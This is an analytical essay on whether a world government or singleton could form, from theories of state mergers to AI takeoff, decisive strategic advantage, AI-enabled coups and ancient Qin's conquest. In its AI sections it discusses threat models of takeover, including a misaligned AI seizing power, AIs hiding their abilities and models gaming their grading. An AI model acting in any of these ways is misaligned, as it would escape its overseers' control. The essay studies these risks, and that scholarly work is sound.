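The other pressure is the struggle for recognition, an idea Wendt takes from the philosopher Hegel. People want others to accept that they, and the groups they belong to, have rights. They will sometimes risk their lives for this, so an order that refuses recognition to some of its members is unstable in the long run. Once states have accepted one another's rights, they can also begin to think of themselves as a group with common rules worth defending.

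Wendt illustrates the step to collective security with three states. A and B are at peace, and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile neighbour on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B. His argument for the step to a world state relies more on recognition. A state that respects its neighbours but keeps the right to stop leaves them at its mercy, and Wendt argues that they will keep pressing for enforceable recognition.

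The great powers have the least reason to agree to a world government. In 2003 Wendt expected the spread of destructive weapons to make refusal increasingly dangerous for them. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, concedes that nobody could force the United States to join, and he now considers a moral argument essential to the prediction. He argues that citizens who believe everyone has equal rights can't consistently claim that their government may kill foreigners without answering to anyone else. The argument assumes that liberal democracy has already spread around the world and that people won't tolerate the inconsistency indefinitely, although citizens of democracies have long tolerated it.

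Critics also object to the word "inevitable". Shannon (2005) argues in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little besides death lies beyond human free will. Wendt's theory can accommodate a great deal of free will because it puts no limit on how long the process takes. He even counts decolonisation, which created many new states, as support, since people may need recognition as separate nations before they can willingly join a larger union. That may be true, but if both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

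### Conquest or consent

Carneiro and Wendt disagree about how states would merge. Carneiro writes that independent political units "never willingly surrender their sovereignty", and he counts giving in to a threat as coercion. The Inca, for example, preferred to persuade their neighbours to submit, but they did so with an army ready. In an interview published with his 2005 lecture, Carneiro called the trend towards a world state irresistible, but thought one would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to develop, if it came at all.

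*Political Integration without Warfare*, a reply to Carneiro, presents a more optimistic view of whether communities can unite by consent. It suggests that communities with elected leaders may find it easier to unite than those with hereditary chiefs, and that people could form larger governments peacefully if they saw one another as cousins with common ancestors.

Carneiro's later work also makes the contrast less sharp. He first thought that one strong village had conquered the others one by one, but by 2012 he believed that most early chiefdoms had grown out of alliances. Several villages would follow one leader in a war and give him the power of life and death over their warriors. He normally lost this power when the fighting stopped. As wars became more frequent, a successful leader could keep it with the help of warriors who had become loyal to him, and so become the villages' permanent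 ruler. States in a permanent military alliance might lose their independence in a similar way, without voting to give it up.

Assadi describes more deliberate routes, in which national elites might gradually hand power to international organisations. Hanson has suggested that those elites are already merging into a global one, which could in time become a kind of world government. One sign of this is that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. However, cloning people would bring a country little military or economic advantage, so these rules were easy to agree on. Rules on weapons would be a better test of whether elites are merging.

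Assadi also warns against considering only the organisations that exist now. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether a single state would control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Byzantines and the Persians, because Islam did not yet exist. A new religion or ideology could surprise the world in the same way.

Wendt expects a voluntary union. He doubts that anyone could conquer the world, because the United States has been able to impose so little, even with the strongest armed forces on Earth. His model is the European Union, whose members have given up control over many areas of policy. Wendt acknowledges that they have given up least in defence, the area that matters most for a world state. The European Union has so far fit Carneiro's rule about sovereignty quite well.

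Conquest also leaves a ruler with unwilling subjects. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now the US state of Georgia, left defeated chiefs in office. When Spaniards visited in 1560, one of these chiefs had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked the visitors to help subdue him. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia about half a century later, replaced local chiefs with his own relatives. In Wendt's view, a world conqueror would face the same problem on a much larger scale, and could solve it permanently only by treating the conquered as equals.

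If Carneiro is right that states won't unite without force, and Wendt is right that nobody can conquer the world, then states won't gradually merge into a world government. Assadi thinks a mixture of force and consent is more likely than either alone, partly because it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining voluntarily than all of them. There are already some signs of growth in both directions. *Global State Formation* points out that each leading power has been a larger state than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and that international political organisations have emerged alongside them. A union of willing countries would eventually have to deal with those that refused. It could probably coerce a small country, but if a nuclear power stayed out, the world would still have at least two leading powers.

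### The last merger

Most of these mechanisms depend on an outside enemy. Villages unite against other villages, and in Wendt's example A defends B only because of C. A world government would have no outsiders to fear. Turchin and Gavrilets therefore think that a stable one is unlikely, and that any that formed would rapidly split, unless people found some new basis for cooperation on that scale. Hanson similarly expects a world government to attract less loyalty and more local complaints than nations do, because people in a nation often feel united when it faces an outside threat.

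Turchin and Gavrilets see a small version of the problem in Europe. They were writing during the financial crisis, when members of the European Union couldn't agree on a common economic policy. One of their explanations is that the Soviet threat had kept quarrels among the members in check until 1989. The other is that the union had grown to 27 members that made major decisions by consensus, without adding any layers between them and the top. Since both changes came before the crisis, we can't tell from the European case how much losing a common enemy mattered.

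If only two blocs were left, the lack of an outside enemy would hinder voluntary union sooner than conquest. The blocs would have no third power to unite against, and fear of each other would help to hold each one together. One bloc could still conquer the other, and would lack an enemy only afterwards, when it had to hold its new subjects. Wendt finds it implausible that mergers would stop at two states that balance each other forever, but Turchin and Gavrilets' theory would predict roughly that outcome if neither bloc could win a war.

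One reply is that shared dangers could take the place of enemies. Memories of two world wars helped bring about European integration, and Wendt suggests that a regional nuclear war might do the same for the whole world. Bostrom's examples of the League of Nations and the United Nations show that catastrophes can produce new institutions, although neither body could force a great power to obey. But states can often deal with a shared danger through something much weaker than a government, as they did with CFCs. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), only some of the scholars who have returned to the subject want a formal world state, while others prefer a much looser system.

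Shared dangers also promote unity differently from enemies. If a group fails to unite against a rival, the rival may conquer it, and after many such wars most of the surviving groups are well organised. There is only one world, so if it fails to unite against a pandemic, no better-organised world will take its place. A shared danger can encourage a merger only by persuading people, and every country will be tempted to let the others bear the burden.

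Wendt also replies that the past could serve as the enemy. Germany today defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state, and citizens of a world state could likewise define themselves by their difference from the age of wars between nations. They would also have a reason to stay, since the world state would protect the equal standing they had struggled for. These motives might be strong in the first generations, but it is less clear that they would move people born centuries after the last war. Existing countries don't settle whether a state can last without outside rivals. Wendt mentions India as evidence that a democracy can govern more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages, but India has rivals on its borders.

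A world state might need less loyalty if it did very little. The one Wendt described in 2015 would control organised violence and could leave taxation, education and culture to its member countries. That would make it easier to join and perhaps easier to hold together. But it might not be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires effective control over things like taxation, and Wendt's state would leave countries free to compete economically. For example, a country that taxed mental outsourcing would be safe from invasion but could still fall behind countries that didn't.

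## The argument that one AI, or the people who control it, could take over suddenly

Wendt and Carneiro estimate that a world state would take at least a century to form, but Bostrom's other route to a singleton could take months. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that AI might at some point improve so quickly that the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else caught up. This would require AI that can speed up its own improvement, a takeoff that is short compared with the gap between the leader and the next project, and a leader that can stop its rivals from catching up afterwards.

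### AI that improves AI

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that this depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and how soon.

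He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one leads to is *k*. For AI, *k* would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If *k* is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two units. If *k* is 1.1, each round is bigger than the last, and the total keeps growing unless something outside the process stops it.

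The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, while one that could rewrite its own software might go through many rounds before a factory was finished.

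Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If *k* is below 1, there is a "fizzle". This could happen because many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each further improvement, so a million copies of a brilliant scientist might achieve little more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, there is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy and no single project contributes much of the progress. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an explosion.

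He expects an explosion, partly because of human evolution. *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from earlier apes, so greater intelligence doesn't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. Humans have also made rapid progress without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent of both. According to Miles Brundage's *Superintelligence review*, Bostrom similarly stresses that people could copy and edit digital minds and give them more memory, and he thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, AI might pass through the human range quickly.

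The evolutionary evidence only weakly supports any particular value of *k*. Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified" and notes that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which would hide some of the increase in difficulty. He also says nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate *k* the way physicists could for a reactor.

### How a short lead could become a long one

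A fast takeoff would put one project in charge only if it got well ahead of its rivals. When progress accelerates, a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability. Suppose a project's capability doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, and so on, so that the whole process would finish within a year. A rival follows the same path one month later. At the start, the leader is about 8 percent ahead. After eleven months it is twice as capable as the rival, a week before the end about five times as capable, and a day before the end about thirty times. No real process could follow this curve all the way, but it shows how a second project could be well into its own takeoff and still be far behind. Grace finds this possibility in Bostrom's chapter.

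The rival in this example learns nothing from the leader. Countries do learn from one another. When Yudkowsky wrote, China was growing at around 8 percent a year and Australia at 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import the genetic changes that made early humans more intelligent, and they fell further and further behind.

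One AI project would pull far ahead of the others, as humans did of chimpanzees, if there were only a few projects, they kept their research secret, and improvements to one system were hard to transfer to another. In Yudkowsky's most extreme version, a late breakthrough turns a seven-day lead into a huge technological advantage. The leading AI can then shut down its competitors or restrict their growth, and so become a singleton. At the other extreme, many similar AIs buy and sell improvements, those that fall behind catch up cheaply, and nobody ends up in charge.

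He leans towards the first outcome, mainly because he expects the returns to be so high that nothing else matters much. If one discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be very unlikely to make the same discovery in that time. The discoverer would also gain more by using it than by selling it. But he concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code, and that AI research might go the same way. One of his examples of a late breakthrough was predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved this by 2020, without superintelligence and without giving its makers power over their competitors.

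A small project would need an enormous jump in ability to take over. In Grace's guide, Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that the team might only need to overcome the armed forces that could stop it, rather than outproduce everyone. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

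### Getting ahead by keeping secrets

A project might not need to innovate faster than everyone else combined to get ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines several projects that can each use everything others publish plus their own secret discoveries. Suppose outside researchers publish 100 innovations a year, while the leading project makes 12 secret ones and its closest rival makes 10. After three years, the leader can use 336 innovations, the rival 330 and everyone else 300. The leader is ahead although it produced only about a tenth of the total. If having more innovations helps a project make new ones, the lead will grow faster.

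Christiano expects AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, responded that a lead of four months to three years, depending on the speed, would then correspond to a lead of about 30 years during the Industrial Revolution. He thinks this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He gave a more than 30 percent chance that some project could gain one even in the future Christiano expects.

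The model depends on outsiders continuing to publish. If they noticed what the leader was doing, they could pool their secrets and withhold them from it. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. If it succeeded, he would count it as another project that might gain the advantage. But an advantage held by most of the world would be much less alarming than one held by a single company.

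Kokotajlo later acknowledged a mistake in the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in calendar time shrinks as innovation speeds up. A project that is one year's work ahead would be only about five weeks ahead if everyone began to work ten times as fast, so the leader has to keep adding to its lead. Secrecy also costs money, since a project that doesn't sell its innovations may fall behind one that does. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is reasonably likely, because one company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could keep them for decades.

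### Who would have the lead

A decisive lead could belong to an AI, a state, or a small group within a state or company.

An AI could gain enough of an advantage to take over if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended and couldn't correct it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use its advantage to form a singleton, partly because it might accept more risk. A government would almost certainly refuse an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that cared about the resources of distant galaxies might accept it. Copies of an AI with the same goals might also trust one another more than the members of a human organisation do. This assumes that the AI would act as one agent. Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that a very large AI would have to split into parts with their own goals, which could then compete with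 one another.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a state a decisive economic and military advantage, and treats the race between democracies and China as a matter of survival. But a state might not use such an advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this advantage to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted, but the United States didn't. The temptation to act might be stronger with superintelligence, because it could perhaps bring down a rival government without bloodshed.

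Far fewer people may control an AI project than work on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. Would-be dictators have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only a few leaders, people could no longer block a coup by refusing to take part. The group might be inside the government or an AI company.

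Taking over one country wouldn't create a singleton unless that country was also far ahead of the others. A coup could contribute to such a lead, since a small group with full control of a country could more easily direct the whole economy towards gaining ground on foreign rivals.

An attempt by people to take power could also end with an AI in control. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check while they did so. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to pursue those goals. On the other hand, a project with an obedient AI might choose not to take over. Kokotajlo suggests that it might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

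### Outgrowing the world without a war

A country with a lead in AI might not have to attack anyone to become dominant. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether one country could grow until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. He leaves aside whether others would use force to stop it.

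One country couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if all countries grew at the same steady rate, since their shares of world output would never change. But Davidson expects AGI to make growth accelerate. At present, a richer country can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots can do the work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which raises output further, so the economy grows faster as it gets larger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

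In his simplest model, countries don't trade or copy one another, and the size of each economy at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting size and *k* determines how strongly size increases growth. (This *k* is unrelated to Yudkowsky's.) At any moment, the growth rate is *k* times the current size. Suppose *k* is 0.01, time is in years, and two economies start with sizes of 2 and 1. The larger one begins by growing at 2 percent a year and the smaller one at 1 percent.

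| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always 50 years behind. That lag produces a much larger gap in size once the larger economy is growing quickly. Davidson gives a less extreme case in which the leader starts 50 percent larger. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, that puts it 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader will be 128 times as large.

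The formula gives the larger economy an infinite size in year 50, so actual growth has to depart from the formula before then. The argument depends on how fast growth becomes before it reaches its limits. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, the stock of machines and factories might double in weeks, which would be much more than fast enough.

### Trade and the need for half the world

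The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading and the other countries continued to trade with one another, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

A lead in AI might let one country produce more than the rest of the world combined. Davidson estimates that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would be eight to three, and its share would be just over 70 percent. The same increase would give China about two thirds.

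Allies could also combine to produce more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent, so losing any one member would take the bloc below half.

Even a country with more than half of world output depends on others for essential goods. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce advanced computer chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace those machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leading country would still have more than half of what remained. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, output would soon recover, so the country might accept the loss. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate terms that let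 it keep increasing its lead.

This reply relies on the damage being spread evenly. If the leader had 60 percent of world output and lost two thirds of it, while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50 percent. A country that led in AI but depended on foreign factories could easily suffer the larger loss.

### Copying the leader

Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest objection, because others can copy the discoveries a leader has to make. This is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. It already happens in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a graph showing how performance improved with more computing power made similar systems easier to build.

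The leader's own companies would probably spread its technology. Suppose American companies have the best AI. To make the most of it, they need workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. They might sell their AI's services to German manufacturers, whose workers would follow its instructions to convert existing factories to make robots. Those robots would build more robots, also in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might even keep most of the profits.

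The American government could ban these sales, but each ban would make the country poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese companies. The government would also have to stop foreigners from buying even one robot or chip to take apart. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this now, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies to dominate them.

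Kokotajlo replied that leaks and spying would matter much less once AI was doing the research, because human spies and engineers work at human speed. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal rate, a product that took an engineering team six months to copy would be the equivalent of fifty years out of date by the time they finished. Foreign spies would also have fewer people to recruit, because AI systems would hold most of the secrets. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start, perhaps of months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

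Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thought more technology spreads through products and publications than through spies. He also expected the followers to have capable AI, which would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo was imagining a period when only the leader had superintelligence, and Davidson granted that in a very fast takeoff, AI six months behind might be too weak to copy the leader's products in time.

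They still disagreed about what would happen next. Software can't keep improving forever, and when progress slows, the followers will get AI that is about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories takes many more years, they will have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader's industry to be out of reach by the time the followers have comparable AI. The outcome therefore depends on whether the leader's advantage in AI lasts longer than it takes to transform the physical economy.

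Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, because it could control the whole economy and might want domination for its own sake. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. If they succeeded, a bloc would be in charge, and it might not hold together well enough to be a singleton.

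Members of such a bloc might worry about setting a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. He replies that people sometimes take such risks, as those who stage coups do, and that AI might let members bind themselves never to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might unite the members against outsiders without giving them a reason to exclude each other. And if a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

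### Claiming resources in space

Accelerating growth might give a country only a temporary lead. Once the country had made nearly every possible discovery, its technology would stop improving and others could catch up. Davidson argues that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead.

Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. Suppose a country produced 90 percent of the world's output when space industry became practical, and claimed the same share of the solar system's resources. Other countries could later copy all of its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

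A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the resources in space, particularly if others foresaw its expansion and resisted. It could get more if the first to arrive had a large advantage, or if it convinced others that it would respect their independence. Davidson leaves open whether the race for these resources would favour a single winner. If it didn't, a country would have to become dominant on Earth before expanding into space could make its dominance last.

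### A single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he finds unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's useful intellectual work.

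A company trying to take over with its AI would still need machines and factories. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, more than any company could buy. But if a company acquired $1 trillion of it and used its AI to double that capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At the rate he expects soon after AGI, one doubling a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. He later decided to judge the company by its abilities after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, which makes monthly doubling more plausible, though he still thought it unlikely.

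Existing companies might also demand a large share of the gains. ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait a few months to work with the next AI developer. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could find ways around this, for example by persuading ASML's employees to change sides or by building rival machines with parts from its suppliers. Davidson thinks replacing ASML would take many months, which could use up most of the leading AI developer's head start.

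A company has one advantage over a country in that it can more easily avoid selling technology that would help others catch up. But it would have to build most of the world's industry under governments that could regulate it, tax it or break it up. Those governments would have strong reasons to act early, since factories that could outproduce the rest of the world could also make weapons.

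## The argument that power will stay divided

Many people doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to rule everyone else. Some expect a leader's discoveries to spread before the leader can exploit them. Others expect threatened states to combine against the leader or deter it from attacking. For example, a company whose factories could outproduce the world would alarm every government, and governments could stop it if the factories took years to build. Either the spread of discoveries or resistance from other states could be enough to keep power divided, so a singleton that formed by force would have to overcome both.

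### Many small innovations

Hanson debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, and argued that progress would be gradual and shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry did. Mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Each invention gave other people something to build on, and the world industrialised over decades, with no clear date when it happened.

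If progress comes from thousands of small improvements made in different places, even the best project makes only a few of them and has to get the rest from others. To get ahead of the rest of the world on its own, it would have to improve faster than everyone else combined. Hanson thought this applied to minds as well as machines. In his view, an intelligent system's abilities depend mostly on a huge stock of specific knowledge and skills, which many people have to develop and can sell to one another.

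His test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. Engelbart's team planned to use its own tools to make better tools, the same loop that is supposed to produce an intelligence explosion. The team didn't take over the computer industry. Other people adopted its ideas and combined them with their own. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak because a mouse doesn't improve the brain of the person who designs the next mouse, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the designer too.

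Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads. This looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, but his argument about sharing doesn't depend on it. He still doubts the popular vision of a single AGI without internal conflicts that grows until nothing can compete with it. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he points out that competition and selection among organisms, firms and nations best explain most broad trends in history.

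### Weaker AI comes first

Christiano made a new case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he describes a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require annual growth of about 19 percent, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent.

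A "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than anything in economic history. If superintelligence arrived on the same date in both cases, a slow takeoff would also bring large changes sooner than a fast one. *Takeoff speeds* makes this point in a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress".

Christiano's main reason is that shortly before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version that is still useful. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is very good at it, and companies and armies will already be using the mediocre kind when the better kind arrives. A project that built the first superintelligence would then face opponents with AI almost as good as its own, who would be much harder to defeat than armed forces without AI.

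Yudkowsky objected that some inventions have no useful weaker version. No country had a slightly worse atomic bomb the year before the first one worked. His favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons.

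Christiano admits that this example is awkward for his argument. He replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for producing technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better at science could go unmade. Similarly, a company that had somehow forgotten to set up a sales department might go from selling almost nothing to selling millions of products overnight once it created one. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and look hard for simple changes that would make them ten times better. They are therefore less likely to leave such a large gain for one lucky project to find.

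Steady progress might look sudden from outside. Suppose a system's ability triples every year on a scale where an average person scores 100. When it goes from 5 to 15, specialists might notice a better result on some test, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it could transform society. Yudkowsky adds that regulators might keep useful systems off the market for years, and that an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities. In either case, AI could be close to dangerous while having little visible effect on the economy. Christiano wasn't certain of his own view, and in 2022 he gave about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

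A fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily produce a single winner. Assadi notes that several countries might go through one at the same time or in quick succession, without any of them gaining an overwhelming lead.

### Whether a slow takeoff could still have a winner

Kokotajlo replied that slow progress doesn't guarantee divided power, because a leader could still get ahead by hoarding its discoveries. Christiano responded that a project that sold nothing would lose the income that pays for further inventions, and in a rapidly growing economy it would soon be poor by comparison.

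Kokotajlo answered that outside funding could sustain a project for long enough. DeepMind, for example, had lost money for years while its parent company covered the losses. A company can also sell the use of a product without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could fund one secretive project without selling anything, by taxing a booming AI economy, and the project's budget would grow as fast as the economy did.

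Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth accelerated. But he thought it implausible that a company could do the same while still a small part of the world economy. His argument is therefore much better evidence against a takeover by a company than against one by the United States or China.

Kokotajlo also denies that economic growth would give enough warning. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output had hardly begun to accelerate. He thinks people could likewise lose control of the future to AI before growth picks up, because an AI might need less time to overcome its opponents than businesses need to put new technology to use.

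Christiano himself said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *"Sock puppets"*. The fear is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A takeover that soon would almost certainly come before world output had doubled in four years, since the economy is still growing by only a few percent a year.

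Humans could lose power even if it stays divided, so this warning doesn't depend on a singleton forming. Many AI systems with different goals might push people aside and continue the top-level competition among themselves. A singleton would form only if one system defeated the others or if they came to act as a single agent.

### Why threatened states might combine

If one country did get ahead, the others might join forces. This is the central prediction of balance-of-power theory. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote a summary by the political scientist Jack Levy, in which no state comes to dominate the rest because the threat of domination leads other major states to resist. These states can form alliances (external balancing) and strengthen themselves, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions (internal balancing).

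As in Wendt's example of three states, each state resists domination to protect itself. The theorist Kenneth Waltz thought this applied wherever independent states wanted to survive and had no authority above them. Modern Europe seems to fit, since the Habsburgs and France each tried and failed to dominate the continent between 1495 and 1815.

However, balancing is a burden, and a state benefits when others take it on. If five countries face the same threat, each would prefer the other four to fight. Some may stay neutral, and others may join the leader in return for a share of the gains. It is also not always clear whom to resist. A country may reasonably fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger power far away. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI, observing that the second to tenth strongest countries in the world could gang up on the strongest but usually don't.

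### How Qin defeated six rivals

Ancient China is a hard case for the theory because its states competed for centuries before one of them conquered all the others. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Hui compares early modern Europe with this system, which she dates to 656–221 BC. For its first three centuries, the Chinese system behaved as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each grew powerful and tried to dominate, but each failed because of hostile alliances, internal quarrels or overexpansion.

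Qin, the eventual winner, was long one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BC it reformed its government, replacing aristocratic officials with people chosen for ability and extending its administration down to individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them into the army. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before the reforms and 51 of 95 afterwards.

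Few of these reforms were new. Qin copied many from earlier powers, especially Wei, but carried them out more thoroughly. This complicates Hanson's argument, since techniques of government had spread widely among the Chinese states and one of them still won. Copying helped Qin overtake the leading states, and Qin then kept advancing. Its rivals had adopted some of the same reforms, but by the time they most needed to catch up, Qin had taken so much of their land and killed so many of their soldiers that they couldn't recover.

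Several of Qin's victims proposed a balancing alliance in the 330s and 320s BC. But they also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting each other. Qin wasn't obviously the main danger at first, because Qi was stronger until 288 BC. Qin helped to turn an alliance against Qi, which suffered a crushing defeat in 284. Qin stood out as the greatest threat only after that, when most of the states that might have stopped it were already badly weakened.

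Qin also broke up alliances by bribery and fraud. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if Chu abandoned its alliance with Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu attacked in anger, lost the war, and lost more land. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

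Hui counts only eight allied responses to the 51 wars that Qin started. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. By 257 BC it held about half the territory in the system, and its six rivals together could no longer match it. It had expanded piece by piece, using each conquest as a base for the next. In 236 BC it switched to rapid conquest because its strategist Li Si feared that delay would let the others form another alliance. The last of the six fell in 221 BC.

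Qin's success took 135 years and didn't depend on any single breakthrough. Gradual progress could help a leader in the same way, because no step might seem alarming enough to justify a costly response. States may also fail to unite even when they understand the danger. Han and Wei understood it, but they were so weak that they gave up territory without fighting.

### Europe and the wider record

Hui thinks Europe's would-be conquerors failed partly because they weakened themselves. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left rulers close to bankruptcy and with little control over their own officials and troops. The rulers could win battles but couldn't hold or profit from what they conquered.

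Revolutionary France abolished many of these practices and introduced universal conscription. Under Napoleon it came close to following Qin's path, but it had to invent most of its methods, and its revolution alarmed other states from the beginning. Many of the states it conquered also had weak administrations that were hard to take over, while Qin could turn its defeated rivals into provinces. Hui concludes that universal domination and a balance of power are equally possible outcomes of competition. She warns against treating either as the normal result, because so much depends on what the competitors do.

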